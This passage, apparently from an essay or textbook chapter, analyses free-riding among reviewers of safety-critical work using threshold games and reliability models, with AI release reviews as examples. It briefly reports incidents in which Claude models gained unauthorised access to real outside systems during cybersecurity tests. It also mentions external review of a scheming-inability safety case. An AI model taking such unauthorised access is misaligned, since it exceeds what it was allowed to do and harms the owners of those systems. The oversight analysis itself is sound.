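# Free-riding and strategic substitution in layered review of safety-critical work

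## Layered review and the free-rider problem

In layered review, several people or bodies check the same piece of work before someone responsible for it signs it off. It is common where a mistake could have serious consequences, as in aircraft design, drug approval and, in the last few years, the release of powerful AI systems. Layers are used because any one reviewer overlooks things that another may catch.

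In economics, the free-rider problem arises when everyone gains from a job but only the person who does it bears the burden, so each person has some reason to leave it to the others. Layered review fits this description well. Everyone involved is better off if a dangerous error is found, but finding it takes a reviewer long hours of careful reading. A reviewer who trusts the other reviewers may therefore skim, and so may the person in charge after seeing their approvals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to work out when this should happen in simple models. Evidence is needed to establish how closely people and machines behave like those models.

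### Five reviewers and one signature

Suppose an organisation has built a new AI model and wants to release it. Its staff have written a safety assessment arguing that the model will not cause serious harm. Five reviewers check the assessment, and then it goes to the head of the organisation, who may read it closely or hardly at all before signing it.

The *principal*, or head, is the person who answers for the work, appoints the reviewers and signs off, and can also check the work directly. A *reviewer* is a person or machine assigned to look for errors in someone else's work. Each reviewer can either do a *careful check*, which takes real effort and has a private cost *c*, or sign without looking.

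Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has similar written procedures. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, in-house experts draft a "Risk Report" on the company's models. Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions, and Anthropic notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Full outside review is required when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, can also request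 an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, policy history).

Reading such a report is a lot of work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part on misaligned models alone is more than 60 pages long. It includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so one of the reviewers is already an AI.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much work a careful check takes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. It argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week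 on the safety case for three months, or about four person-months in all. They read it separately before comparing notes. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each and criticised each other's findings. The team concluded that the test results gave only weak support to the most important claim, that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case in deciding to deploy the model, so the document they checked may not have affected that decision.

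Layered review is also used outside companies. Outside specialists read early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the report. More such arrangements are planned. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

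### The arithmetic of layers

The usual argument for layered review relies on multiplying the reviewers' chances of missing an error. The *miss probability*, *m*, is the chance that one reviewer overlooks an error that is present. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, both miss the same error one time in a hundred. With *n* independent reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is *mⁿ*. Three reviewers who each miss 10% let through 0.1%, and the five in the example let through 0.001%, or one error in 100,000. The *escape probability* is the chance that an error passes every layer, including the principal. If the head signs without reading, it stays at 0.001%.

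Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Anthropic used it in 2024 to plan safeguards against misuse of its models. The plan combined access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways around the other layers. Each layer was meant to catch what earlier ones missed.

The multiplication rule assumes that misses are independent, which fails when reviewers share the same blind spots. It also assumes that *m* stays the same as layers are added, an assumption that gets much less attention. This is reasonable for a software filter, which runs the same computation whether or not a second filter follows it, although the engineers who maintain it may relax. But human reviewers can adjust their effort to the number of other reviewers, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that guards at nuclear sites do something similar.

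Even modest slackening greatly raises the chance that an error gets through. Suppose that a reviewer who reads carefully misses 10% of errors, one who signs without reading misses all of them, and each of five reviewers reads carefully only half the time, independently of the others. Each reviewer then has a 55% chance of missing an error, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5%. That is roughly 5,000 times the 1 in 100,000 chance if all five always read carefully. If each reads carefully less than about 41% of the time, the five together miss more errors than a single reviewer who always does.

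### Why a reviewer might stop reading

The same multiplication gives reviewers a reason to slacken. Each careful check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so when others have already checked, there is little left to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone takes it for granted that the assessment contains a serious error, that catching it is worth 1,000 hours of work to each of the six parties (the five reviewers and the head), and that a careful check takes the reviewer 50 hours. Assume for now that the head does not read the assessment.

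| Careful checks by others | Escape probability without one more check | Escape probability with it | Worth of that check to the reviewer | Worth to all six parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 900 hours | 5,400 hours |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90 hours | 540 hours |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 9 hours | 54 hours |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.09 hours | 0.54 hours |

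A reviewer gains by reading the work if they expect at most one colleague to read it. If two colleagues are already reading, a third check would take 50 hours and be worth only 9 hours to the reviewer who does it. So two of the five reviewers read the work, and the other three sign without reading it. The probability that an error escapes is then 1%, a thousand times what the multiplication rule gives for five readers.

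In game theory, a *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Here the public good is the *safety good*, the benefit of the work being free of serious error, which is worth *v* to each party. A reviewer who never opened the file gains as much from a sound assessment as one who spent a week on it.

*Free-riding* means saving one's own effort because others' effort provides the shared benefit. The three who sign without reading can each expect a benefit worth 990 hours without any effort, while the two who read each end up with 940.

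A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own. Two readers and three signers form one, because a reader who stopped would save 50 hours and lose 90, and a signer who started would spend 50 to gain 9. An equilibrium need not be good for the group. Here nobody makes a third careful check, although the last column of the table shows that it would be worth slightly more to the six parties together than the 50 hours it takes. If the tally also included people outside the organisation whom an unsafe model could hurt, 56 people with the same stake would be enough to justify a fourth. The definition also doesn't specify which two reviewers read, so five reviewers who never discuss it could easily end up with no readers.

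Efforts are *strategic substitutes* when more effort by one party lowers the gain from effort by another, as the falling values in the table's fourth column show. The head's effort is also a substitute for the reviewers' effort. If the reviewers expect the head to read as carefully as they do, one of the two reviewers has reason to drop out. Trust in the authors also weakens the incentive to check. If the reviewers think there is only a one-in-ten chance of an error, every benefit in the table shrinks to a tenth, and individual incentives support only one careful check.

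Efforts are *strategic complements* when more effort by one party raises another party's gain from effort. Suppose the head will delay a release only if at least two reviewers object. A reviewer who is the only one reading carefully then achieves nothing, but careful reading becomes worthwhile once a colleague does it too.

An episode at Anthropic may be a real example of complements, because an outside check led to more checking inside. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August 2026, while assembling material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then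 widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. This is a single case, however, and luck played a part, since the staff were not looking for incidents when they came across the missed transcripts.

*Moral hazard* is the incentive problem that arises when a task takes effort that others cannot observe. The head sees five signatures, and a signature after 50 hours of reading looks the same as one after five minutes. Some reviewers lessen the problem by disclosing what they did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their own work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based on the company's report alone. METR had extensive non-public data when it reviewed another section of the same report. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section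 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A principal told only that each section had been "reviewed" could not know how different the two reviews were.

### Other causes of weak review

Free-riding is a response to incentives. The reviewer could find the error and has some idea how much work the search would take, but holds back because other people's effort makes it seem not worth doing. Plenty of poor review has other causes, though it can look exactly the same to the person in charge.

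A small mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how hard it is to tell whether free-riding caused a review failure. METR (2026) found that the report's summary of a staff survey about how they used the company's model counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate for other reasons as well, including the survey's size and framing, although later evidence from elsewhere led it to accept the conclusion that the risk was very low. The miscount was still in the text when METR received it. Perhaps each earlier reader assumed that another had checked the tally, but they may also have been tired or never have seen the raw answers. The error itself doesn't favour any of these explanations.

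Fatigue lowers the quality of a review regardless of who else is reviewing. Barrett and colleagues list alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine reports) among the predictable ways in which human oversight of AI fails. Rest or a lighter load should help a tired reviewer, but telling them that nobody else has looked may do little. Fatigue can also lead a willing reviewer to free-ride, because another hour of reading takes more effort when they are already exhausted, which raises *c*.

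An incompetent reviewer makes a real effort but has a high *m*. A reviewer who does not understand how the tests work can spend the full 50 hours and still miss the flaw. A bonus for finding errors will not change that, but training might. Some members of the team that examined Google DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before, and the whole team began by studying the method.

Diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for the weakening of a person's sense of duty as more people share it, is harder to separate from free-riding. Both get worse as the number of reviewers grows, so a finding that people in larger groups check less is compatible with either. They differ in how much a reviewer's behaviour depends on beliefs about the others. Suppose a reviewer learns that the other four signed without reading. A free-rider starts to read, because a careful check is now worth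 900 hours. Someone whose sense of duty has weakened may still feel only one-fifth responsible and sign without reading. A reviewer can be subject to both at once, and few organisations test how their reviewers respond to such news.

Conflict of interest is a separate incentive problem. A reviewer who depends on the developer for income may gain from not finding an error, even when no one else is reviewing the work. Anthropic tries to avoid this by ruling out outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and it gives teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies as an example of whom not to choose. NPR reported that outside evaluators still face potential conflicts of interest and a power imbalance with the companies they assess.

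The diagnosis matters because adding another reviewer, the obvious remedy, works much better for some of these causes than for others. A fresh, competent sixth reviewer can make up for five who are tired or lack the expertise. But if the five are free-riding, the sixth faces the same incentives and gives each of them one more person to rely on.

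## The threshold game and when one check replaces another

In the five-reviewer example, nothing settled which two reviewers would read the safety assessment. Reviewers who don't discuss this have to guess what the others will do. Economists study this problem with the *threshold game*. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analysed the game for any group that needs a minimum number of contributors.

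In the review version of the game, *n* reviewers decide simultaneously, without consulting each other, whether to check the work carefully, which takes effort *c*, or sign without looking. If at least *k* of them check, the work is safe and every reviewer gains *v*, including those who signed without looking. If fewer than *k* check, nobody gains anything and the effort of those who checked is wasted. The number *k* is the *threshold*. Everyone knows *n*, *k*, *c* and *v*, and *c* is smaller than *v*. The principal signs whatever comes back and plays no other part for now.

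The threshold game is cruder than the earlier arithmetic, in which every careful check removed nine-tenths of the remaining risk. In the game, a check either completes the required number or changes nothing, as happens under some voting rules.

### When one careful check is enough

The simplest case is *k* = 1, where any one careful reader will find the error and stop the release. Diekmann (1985) analysed this case in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that a reviewer's best choice depends on what the others do. It is best to read if nobody else will, and to sign without looking if somebody else will.

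Suppose that each reviewer checks with the same probability *p*. Someone who checks gets *v* − *c* for certain. Someone who signs without looking gets *v* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 reviewers checks, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). If one option were worth more, everyone would choose it, so *p* can only settle where the two are equal:

*v* − *c* = *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)], which gives (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*v*.

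This is a *symmetric mixed equilibrium*, meaning that identical reviewers all check with the same probability and none can do better by changing. The chance that nobody checks is (1 − *p*)^*n* = (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The table gives the results when a careful check takes effort worth a fifth of the value the reviewer places on safety (*c*/*v* = 0.2).

| Reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Average number of careful checks | Chance that nobody checks |
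|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 55% | 1.66 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 16.7% |

A reviewer with nobody to rely on would always check. Ten reviewers do about as much checking in total as two, but the number who check varies more, so the file more often goes unread. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches *c*/*v*, or 20% here.

This can describe reviewers even if they don't decide at random whether to read. If their workloads vary from week to week and each reviewer knows only their own, those with a light week will read, and their colleagues can only guess how likely they are to do so.

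Since checking and signing without checking are worth the same, each reviewer expects *v* − *c*, which is what they would get if all of them read every file. Diekmann noted how low this payoff is. The equilibrium is worse than universal reading for people outside the organisation who depend on the work, because they bear the risk that nobody checked. Diekmann also linked the outcome in which everyone holds back to diffusion of responsibility, although the equations produce it even if nobody's sense of duty weakens.

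### When the work needs several checks

With a higher threshold, a reviewer can also waste effort when too few others join in to reach it. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) sorts the possibilities into three columns, shown here in terms of review.

| | Lost cause: fewer than *k* − 1 others check | Pivotal: exactly *k* − 1 others check | Redundant: *k* or more others check |
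|---|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | −*c* | *v* − *c* | *v* − *c* |
| Sign without looking | 0 | 0 | *v* |

A check is *pivotal* when the group meets the threshold with it but not without it. In the other two columns, a reviewer who checks loses *c* and gains nothing. A careful check is worth making only if the chance of being pivotal is at least *c*/*v*. If *c*/*v* = 0.2, that chance must be at least one in five.

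If each colleague checks with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 colleagues do so is

*C*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *C*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways of picking *k* − 1 people out of *n* − 1. For any threshold between 1 and *n*, this chance is zero when nobody checks and zero again when everybody does. To find where it peaks, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to *p*. The slope is (*k* − 1)/*p* − (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive for small *p*, negative for large *p*, and zero at

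*p* = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1).

Checks are strategic complements below this value and strategic substitutes above it. Below it, a reviewer's effort is most likely to be wasted because too few colleagues join in. If colleagues become more diligent, the reviewer is more likely to be pivotal and has more reason to read. Above it, the effort is more likely to be wasted because enough colleagues would have read anyway, so more diligence by colleagues gives the reviewer less reason to read. The dividing line is the same if only one colleague becomes more diligent and the others behave as before.

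With five reviewers and a threshold of three, a reviewer has about a 5% chance of being pivotal when each colleague checks one time in ten. The chance peaks at 37.5% when colleagues check half the time (*p* = 0.5), and falls back to about 5% when they check nine times in ten. A reviewer who knew only that their check had a 5% chance of mattering couldn't tell whether their colleagues rarely checked or almost always did.

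Spiller and Bolle describe two familiar games as the extreme cases. In the volunteer's dilemma (*k* = 1), the peak is at zero, so checks are substitutes at every level of diligence. In the stag hunt (*k* = *n*), named after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them take part, the peak is at one, so checks are always complements.

The same news can therefore have opposite effects on different teams. Suppose the principal announces that one reviewer has started reading every file very carefully. This could persuade others that reading is worthwhile on a team where most people have given up, but on a diligent team it gives the others a reason to ease off.

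### Three equilibria for five reviewers

Symmetric equilibria occur at values of *p* where the chance of being pivotal equals *c*/*v*. For *n* = 5, *k* = 3 and *c*/*v* = 0.2, this gives 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 0.2, which has solutions at about 0.24 and 0.76. A third equilibrium is at *p* = 0, because a reviewer who is sure that nobody else will read achieves nothing by reading.

At *p* = 0 the group never reaches its threshold. At *p* = 0.24 it succeeds about 9% of the time, and at *p* = 0.76 about 91%. Which of these three outcomes a given team reaches depends on what the reviewers expect of one another, and is not determined by the model.

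The middle equilibrium, at 24%, is a tipping point and is unlikely to last. If reviewers believe their colleagues check slightly more often than that, a check has a better than one-in-five chance of being pivotal, so they check more and the rate climbs towards 76%. If they believe the rate is slightly below 24%, checking is no longer worthwhile and the rate falls to zero. A small departure from 76% corrects itself because checks are substitutes there, so if colleagues check a little less, each reviewer has more reason to check. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, note that both the highest equilibrium and the one with no checking are stable in standard evolutionary models, in which the choice that does better gradually becomes more common.

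This argument about stability fits a large pool of reviewers who work in changing teams better than a standing panel of five who know one another's habits. The argument assumes that people face similar decisions many times and adjust. Nöldeke and Peña point out that members of a lasting group can react to what particular colleagues did before, and then there is no reason for everyone to keep behaving alike.

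The next table repeats the calculation for every threshold, still with five reviewers and *c*/*v* = 0.2.

| Threshold *k* | Checks become substitutes above *p* = | Tipping point | Highest equilibrium *p* | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.33 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 97% |
| 5 | never | 0.67 | 1 | 100% |

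Groups that need more checks do better in their highest equilibrium, because reviewers who know that nearly everyone must check can't rely much on others. But these groups also have a higher tipping point. A team with a threshold of two recovers as long as its members expect colleagues to check more than 6% of the time, whereas with a threshold of four, checking stops if they expect less than 45%.

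A rise in *c*/*v* can also have a sudden effect. With five reviewers and a threshold of three, the chance of being pivotal is never above 37.5%. As *c*/*v* rises from 0.2 towards 0.375, perhaps because the reviewers have more other work, each reviewer's probability of reading in the highest equilibrium falls from 0.76 to 0.5, and the success rate falls from 91% to 50%. Beyond that point, nobody reads in the only symmetric equilibrium. A principal who had seen the quality of review decline gradually would have little warning of the collapse.

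In all of these equilibria, the reviewers are interchangeable. There are also asymmetric equilibria, including those in which three particular people check and the other two sign without looking. Each of the three is then certain to be pivotal, so each has reason to check, and the group always succeeds. This arrangement is an equilibrium whenever *c* is less than *v*, even if *c* is too high for the symmetric equilibria to exist.

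Everyone does better in the asymmetric outcome, including the people who do the work. With *c*/*v* = 0.2, the three readers each end up with 0.8*v* and the two signers with *v*. In the best symmetric equilibrium, each reviewer can expect only about 0.75*v*. That equilibrium also takes more effort, an average of 3.8 careful checks instead of three, and still fails about 9% of the time. The difficulty is agreeing on who reads, since there are ten ways to choose three readers out of five and everyone would prefer to be one of the two who sign. A principal could solve this by naming the three readers.

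### What a refund would change

A reviewer who spends a month on a review can't get the month back if too few others contribute. Money can be refunded, and Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a version of the game in which people get their contribution back in that case. They found that for every mixed equilibrium without refunds, there is a corresponding one with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

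In the example of five reviewers and a threshold of three, the condition that Nöldeke and Peña give for the refund game shows only a small increase, with *p* rising from 0.760 to 0.767 and the success rate from 90.6% to 91.4%. The refund has a much larger effect on a team with low expectations. If reviewers lost nothing on a wasted check, even a slight chance that two colleagues would read would give a reviewer reason to join them, so the tipping point at 0.24 disappears. Nobody checking is still an equilibrium, since a lone contributor neither gains nor loses, but any small hope of success would upset it.

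In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1987) reached a stronger result for contributions of money. In their simplest case, a group decides whether to pay for a streetlight. People can offer any sum they like, and they get it back if the total falls short. In some equilibria the group doesn't buy the light, even though it is worth more to them than it costs, because nobody can make up the shortfall alone. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that only efficient equilibria remain if players never make offers that are clearly inferior to others they could have made, and if their choices still make sense when others occasionally make mistakes. Bolle notes that the result covers only pure strategies, in which nobody randomises.

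For reviewers, the nearest thing to a refund may be a conditional promise. A reviewer who agrees to read only if two colleagues also commit doesn't risk spending hours on a review that too few others join. Bolle reports that in threshold experiments, sequential contributions work better than simultaneous ones. Suppose three careful checks are needed, and five reviewers decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did. The first two can safely sign without reading, because the last three will know that all of them must read, and will do so. Both arrangements require reviewers to be able to tell a colleague's careful check from a bare signature. If they can't, the third reviewer may mistake the first two signatures for careful checks, and the threshold is missed.

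### When nobody knows how many checks are enough

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the threshold. Real reviewers rarely do, unless a voting rule fixes it. Nobody can say in advance whether finding the flaw in a safety assessment will take one careful reader or four.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the threshold is exactly *x*. A reviewer who expects *C* colleagues to check is pivotal with probability *f*(*C* + 1), so checks are complements while *f* is rising and substitutes while it is falling. The earlier example, where each careful check caught 90% of what remained, works as if the threshold were one with probability 90%, two with probability 9%, three with probability 0.9%, and so on. These probabilities fall from the start, which is why every check in that example was a substitute for the others. If the threshold were equally likely to be any number from one to five,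 a reviewer would have a one-in-five chance of being pivotal whatever the other four did, so checks would be neither substitutes nor complements.

McBride (2003) found that a small increase in uncertainty about the threshold raises participation when the shared benefit is large and lowers it when the benefit is small. For each of the three distributions in McBride's later experimental paper, the next table gives the most players, out of five, who contribute in any equilibrium where no one randomises.

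| Cost as a share of value (*c*/*v*) | Threshold certainly 3 | Equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 | Equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the threshold might be four, a fourth check has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal, which is enough to justify it if checking takes little effort relative to the benefit. But the same uncertainty lowers the third player's chance of being pivotal from certainty to one in three, and if checking takes a lot of effort, this removes the reason to contribute at all. The *v* in the calculation is what safety is worth to the individual reviewer, which may be far less than what it is worth to the public, so safety-critical work does not necessarily belong in the bottom row, even though so much is at stake.

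In the basic game, the threshold is known, and at least one equilibrium has exactly the right number of people contributing. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, showed that when the cost of the good is uncertain, the group often provides too little in every equilibrium. This always happens if there is enough uncertainty, and for some distributions a very small amount is enough. Likewise, better coordination would not have produced the missing third check in the first example, because no single reviewer stood to gain from making it.

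Refunds do not solve this problem. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, studied a game with refunds and an uncertain threshold, in which each player knows only their own value for the good. When every threshold in a range starting from zero is equally likely, the game has only one equilibrium, so players cannot get stuck in a worse one. That equilibrium is still inefficient for any number of players.

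By their formula, a player's best offer is half the difference between what the good is worth to the player and what the player expects the others to give in total, or nothing if that difference is negative. Every extra dollar expected from others reduces a contributor's own offer by 50 cents. Economists call it *crowding out* when one party's effort falls because another's rises. Here the refund causes it, because the more others give, the more likely it is that the project goes ahead and the player's own money is spent rather than returned. If one player starts to value the good more, that player gives more and the others give less, but the expected total still rises.

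### How people play these games

In laboratory games where players choose how much money to contribute, groups typically reach the threshold 30% to 70% of the time. McBride's experiment is closer to the review problem because its players had a yes-or-no choice. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played up to 30 rounds in groups of five that changed every round. Each student had one token to keep or spend, and the group won a prize if enough members spent theirs. When students knew the threshold was three, an average of 3.44 per group spent their token if the prize was worth six tokens to each member, and 2.70 if it was worth three.

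The best symmetric equilibrium has averages of about 3.9 and 3.1. If the students chose independently, their actual averages would mean success in roughly 82% and 57% of rounds, compared with 93% and 72% in that equilibrium. These success rates are calculated from the averages and aren't McBride's own figures. They suggest that people do somewhat worse than the best the model allows without coordination, but far better than in the equilibrium where nobody contributes.

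Uncertainty about the threshold changed contributions much less than it changed the equilibrium without randomising. When the threshold could be anything from one to five, average contributions with the larger prize rose from 3.44 to 3.49, while the equilibrium rises from three contributors to five. With the smaller prize, average contributions fell from 2.70 to 2.50, while the equilibrium falls from three to zero.

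McBride also asked the students how many others they expected to contribute, and used the answers to estimate how likely each student thought they were to be pivotal. Only 65% of decisions fitted the rule of contributing when that chance was at least *c*/*v*, but students who had more reason to think they were pivotal contributed more often, with the rate rising from below half to about three-quarters. So people respond to whether their effort is likely to matter, but much more gradually than the players in the model, who switch completely at a single point.

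Success was rarer in the experiment reported in *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), where the threshold was uncertain and contributions were not refundable. Two players each had ten units of money and could put in none, five or all ten. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20, which was half or all of their combined money. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time. When players could obtain a private hint about the threshold that was 90% accurate, the rate rose to 39%, and when each could also see whether the other had sought the hint, it rose to 50%. In that last condition, pairs who both sought the hint succeeded 69% of the time. Players tended to give more when their partner had sought the hint and less when the partner had not, as people do when they regard efforts as complements. The hint itself stayed private throughout, so the extra success came from seeing that the other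 player had sought it.

The evidence on the volunteer's dilemma fits the theory less well. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports a laboratory test of the game with groups of different sizes. As expected, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the equilibrium prediction was that it would rise. Goeree and colleagues could account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. In a large group, even a few people who volunteer without good strategic reason are enough to prevent complete failure.

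*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) studied volunteering for a kind of review. More than 2,000 people on a German online job site each rated 30 user comments, partly for hate speech, for €0.90. The researchers then told them that, to ensure data quality, their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one person agreed, everyone on the team received a further €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. At those rates, a team of three would have no volunteer about one time in ten, while a team of 300 would have around 160 volunteers when it needed only one.

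About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked it. They also responded to incentives, with more of them volunteering when their bonus depended only on their own work. The ratings' real use seems to have mattered, because team size did affect volunteering in a further experiment where Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra task had no purpose beyond the payment. This is encouraging for safety review, where the purpose is usually obvious, but rating 30 comments takes minutes and a careful check of a safety assessment can take weeks.

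Workers who thought that someone else would probably volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of free-riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look selfish when others were helping. Willing people may also tend to assume that others are willing, in which case their own willingness would cause their optimism about colleagues.

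## Whether an additional reviewer makes the work safer

In the threshold game, a reviewer either checks carefully or signs without looking. Real reviewers also choose how long to read, whether ten hours or a hundred, and may read less when a colleague joins them. A principal who appoints a sixth reviewer therefore can't assume that six people will do more reading in total than five did. The effect of adding a reviewer depends largely on how the reviewers' efforts combine.

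Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the group gets only what its smallest contributor provides, and under the *best-shot* rule, it gets only what its largest contributor provides. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies all three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the people who write and maintain them.

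In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the efforts, depending on the rule. More effort raises this probability, but by less and less. Each party's expected payoff is

*vᵢ* × *P*(*F*) − *cᵢ* × *xᵢ*,

and everyone chooses at the same time.

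### Several readers of one document

When several people read the same document and each is likely to notice different things, their efforts roughly add up. In the earlier safety assessment example, catching the error was worth 1,000 hours of work to each reviewer. Suppose reviewers can now read for as long as they like, and every 50 hours of reading, whoever does it, divides the escape probability by ten.

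The first hour of reading is worth about 45 hours to the person who does it. Each further hour is worth less than the one before, and after 83 hours, when the escape probability is down to 2.2%, another hour is worth only the hour it takes, so a lone reviewer would stop. Five or ten reviewers would also stop at a combined total of 83 hours. Varian proved that, for identical parties in general, the equilibrium total doesn't change as the group grows, although the total that would be best for the group keeps rising. The best total is 118 hours for five reviewers, which would bring the escape probability down to 0.4%, and 133 hours for ten.

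If the reviewers are not identical, the one who values a sound assessment most relative to the burden of reading does all the work. Suppose one of the five values a sound assessment at 1,100 hours instead of 1,000. In equilibrium, that person reads for 85 hours and the other four do not read at all. This result depends on every hour being equally burdensome. If each additional hour is more burdensome than the last, several people will share the work, and a larger panel will do more of it in total.

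An additional reviewer can therefore help a great deal by being better than the others. Suppose the sixth reviewer is an expert who does in 25 hours what takes the others 50. The expert reads for 49 hours, everyone else stops, and the escape probability halves to 1.1%, even though the panel reads far less in total. A larger panel is more likely to include someone like this, which is why Varian found that systems become more reliable as parties of varying efficiency join, provided that reliability depends on their total effort.

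The best-shot rule is a better description if all the readers would notice the same things in the same order, because whatever the quicker or more patient reader finds then includes everything the others find. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the sum, with the most motivated party doing all the work. But under the best-shot rule a keen reviewer has to repeat everything a colleague has done before adding anything, whereas they could add to it directly if efforts were summed. If a colleague is already going to read for 83 hours, the reviewer who values safety at 1,100 hours would have to read for 85 hours for a gain worth about two hours. So a less motivated reviewer can also end up doing the work. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, likewise found that systems with parallel components often correspond to the games of chicken and battle of the sexes, which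 have several equilibria that favour different players.

Most panels probably fall between the sum and the best shot, because reviewers' findings partly overlap. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections*, a 2014 study, simulated the inspection of software code by teams of one to ten. Larger teams found more defects, but with more than seven inspectors the gain was no longer significant, because inspectors increasingly found the same defects. The best team size, taking effort and time into account, was between two and four. This explanation doesn't involve free-riding, so a principal who sees little benefit from extra reviewers can't conclude that they are slacking.

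### One reviewer for each part

Reviewers may instead divide the work, with one examining the test results and another the security arrangements. If a flaw in any part can make the whole fail, the arrangement resembles the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer noted that this rule tends to arise where each individual has a veto over the total.

Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful colleague, so in equilibrium everyone puts in the same effort. That level can be anything from zero up to the amount that the least motivated party would choose alone. In the example, with each part worth as much reading as the whole document was before, five identical reviewers could settle at 83 hours each, at ten hours each or at none. All of them are better off at 83, which is also the best level for the group, so there is no free-riding to correct once they reach it. To get there, they need confidence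 that the others will do their share.

Under the weakest-link rule, too, the number of reviewers makes no difference to reliability as long as they are identical and coordinate on the best equilibrium. If they differ, a larger group tends to be less reliable, the opposite of the result for the sum, because it is more likely to include someone slow or indifferent, whose review limits the reliability of the whole. Suppose a new reviewer needs 100 hours to cut the chance of missing an error by a factor of ten, while the others need 50. The new reviewer stops with a 4.3% chance of missing an error, and the others now stop after 68 hours instead of 83, because further work by them would not improve reliability.

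The rule fits best when an attacker is looking for the weakest part. When errors are accidental, reviewing one part does some good even if a colleague neglects another. If the neglected part has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, the neglect reduces the benefit of reviewing the other parts by only a tenth. The reviewers' efforts are still complements, but only weakly.

### When each reviewer chooses how much to miss

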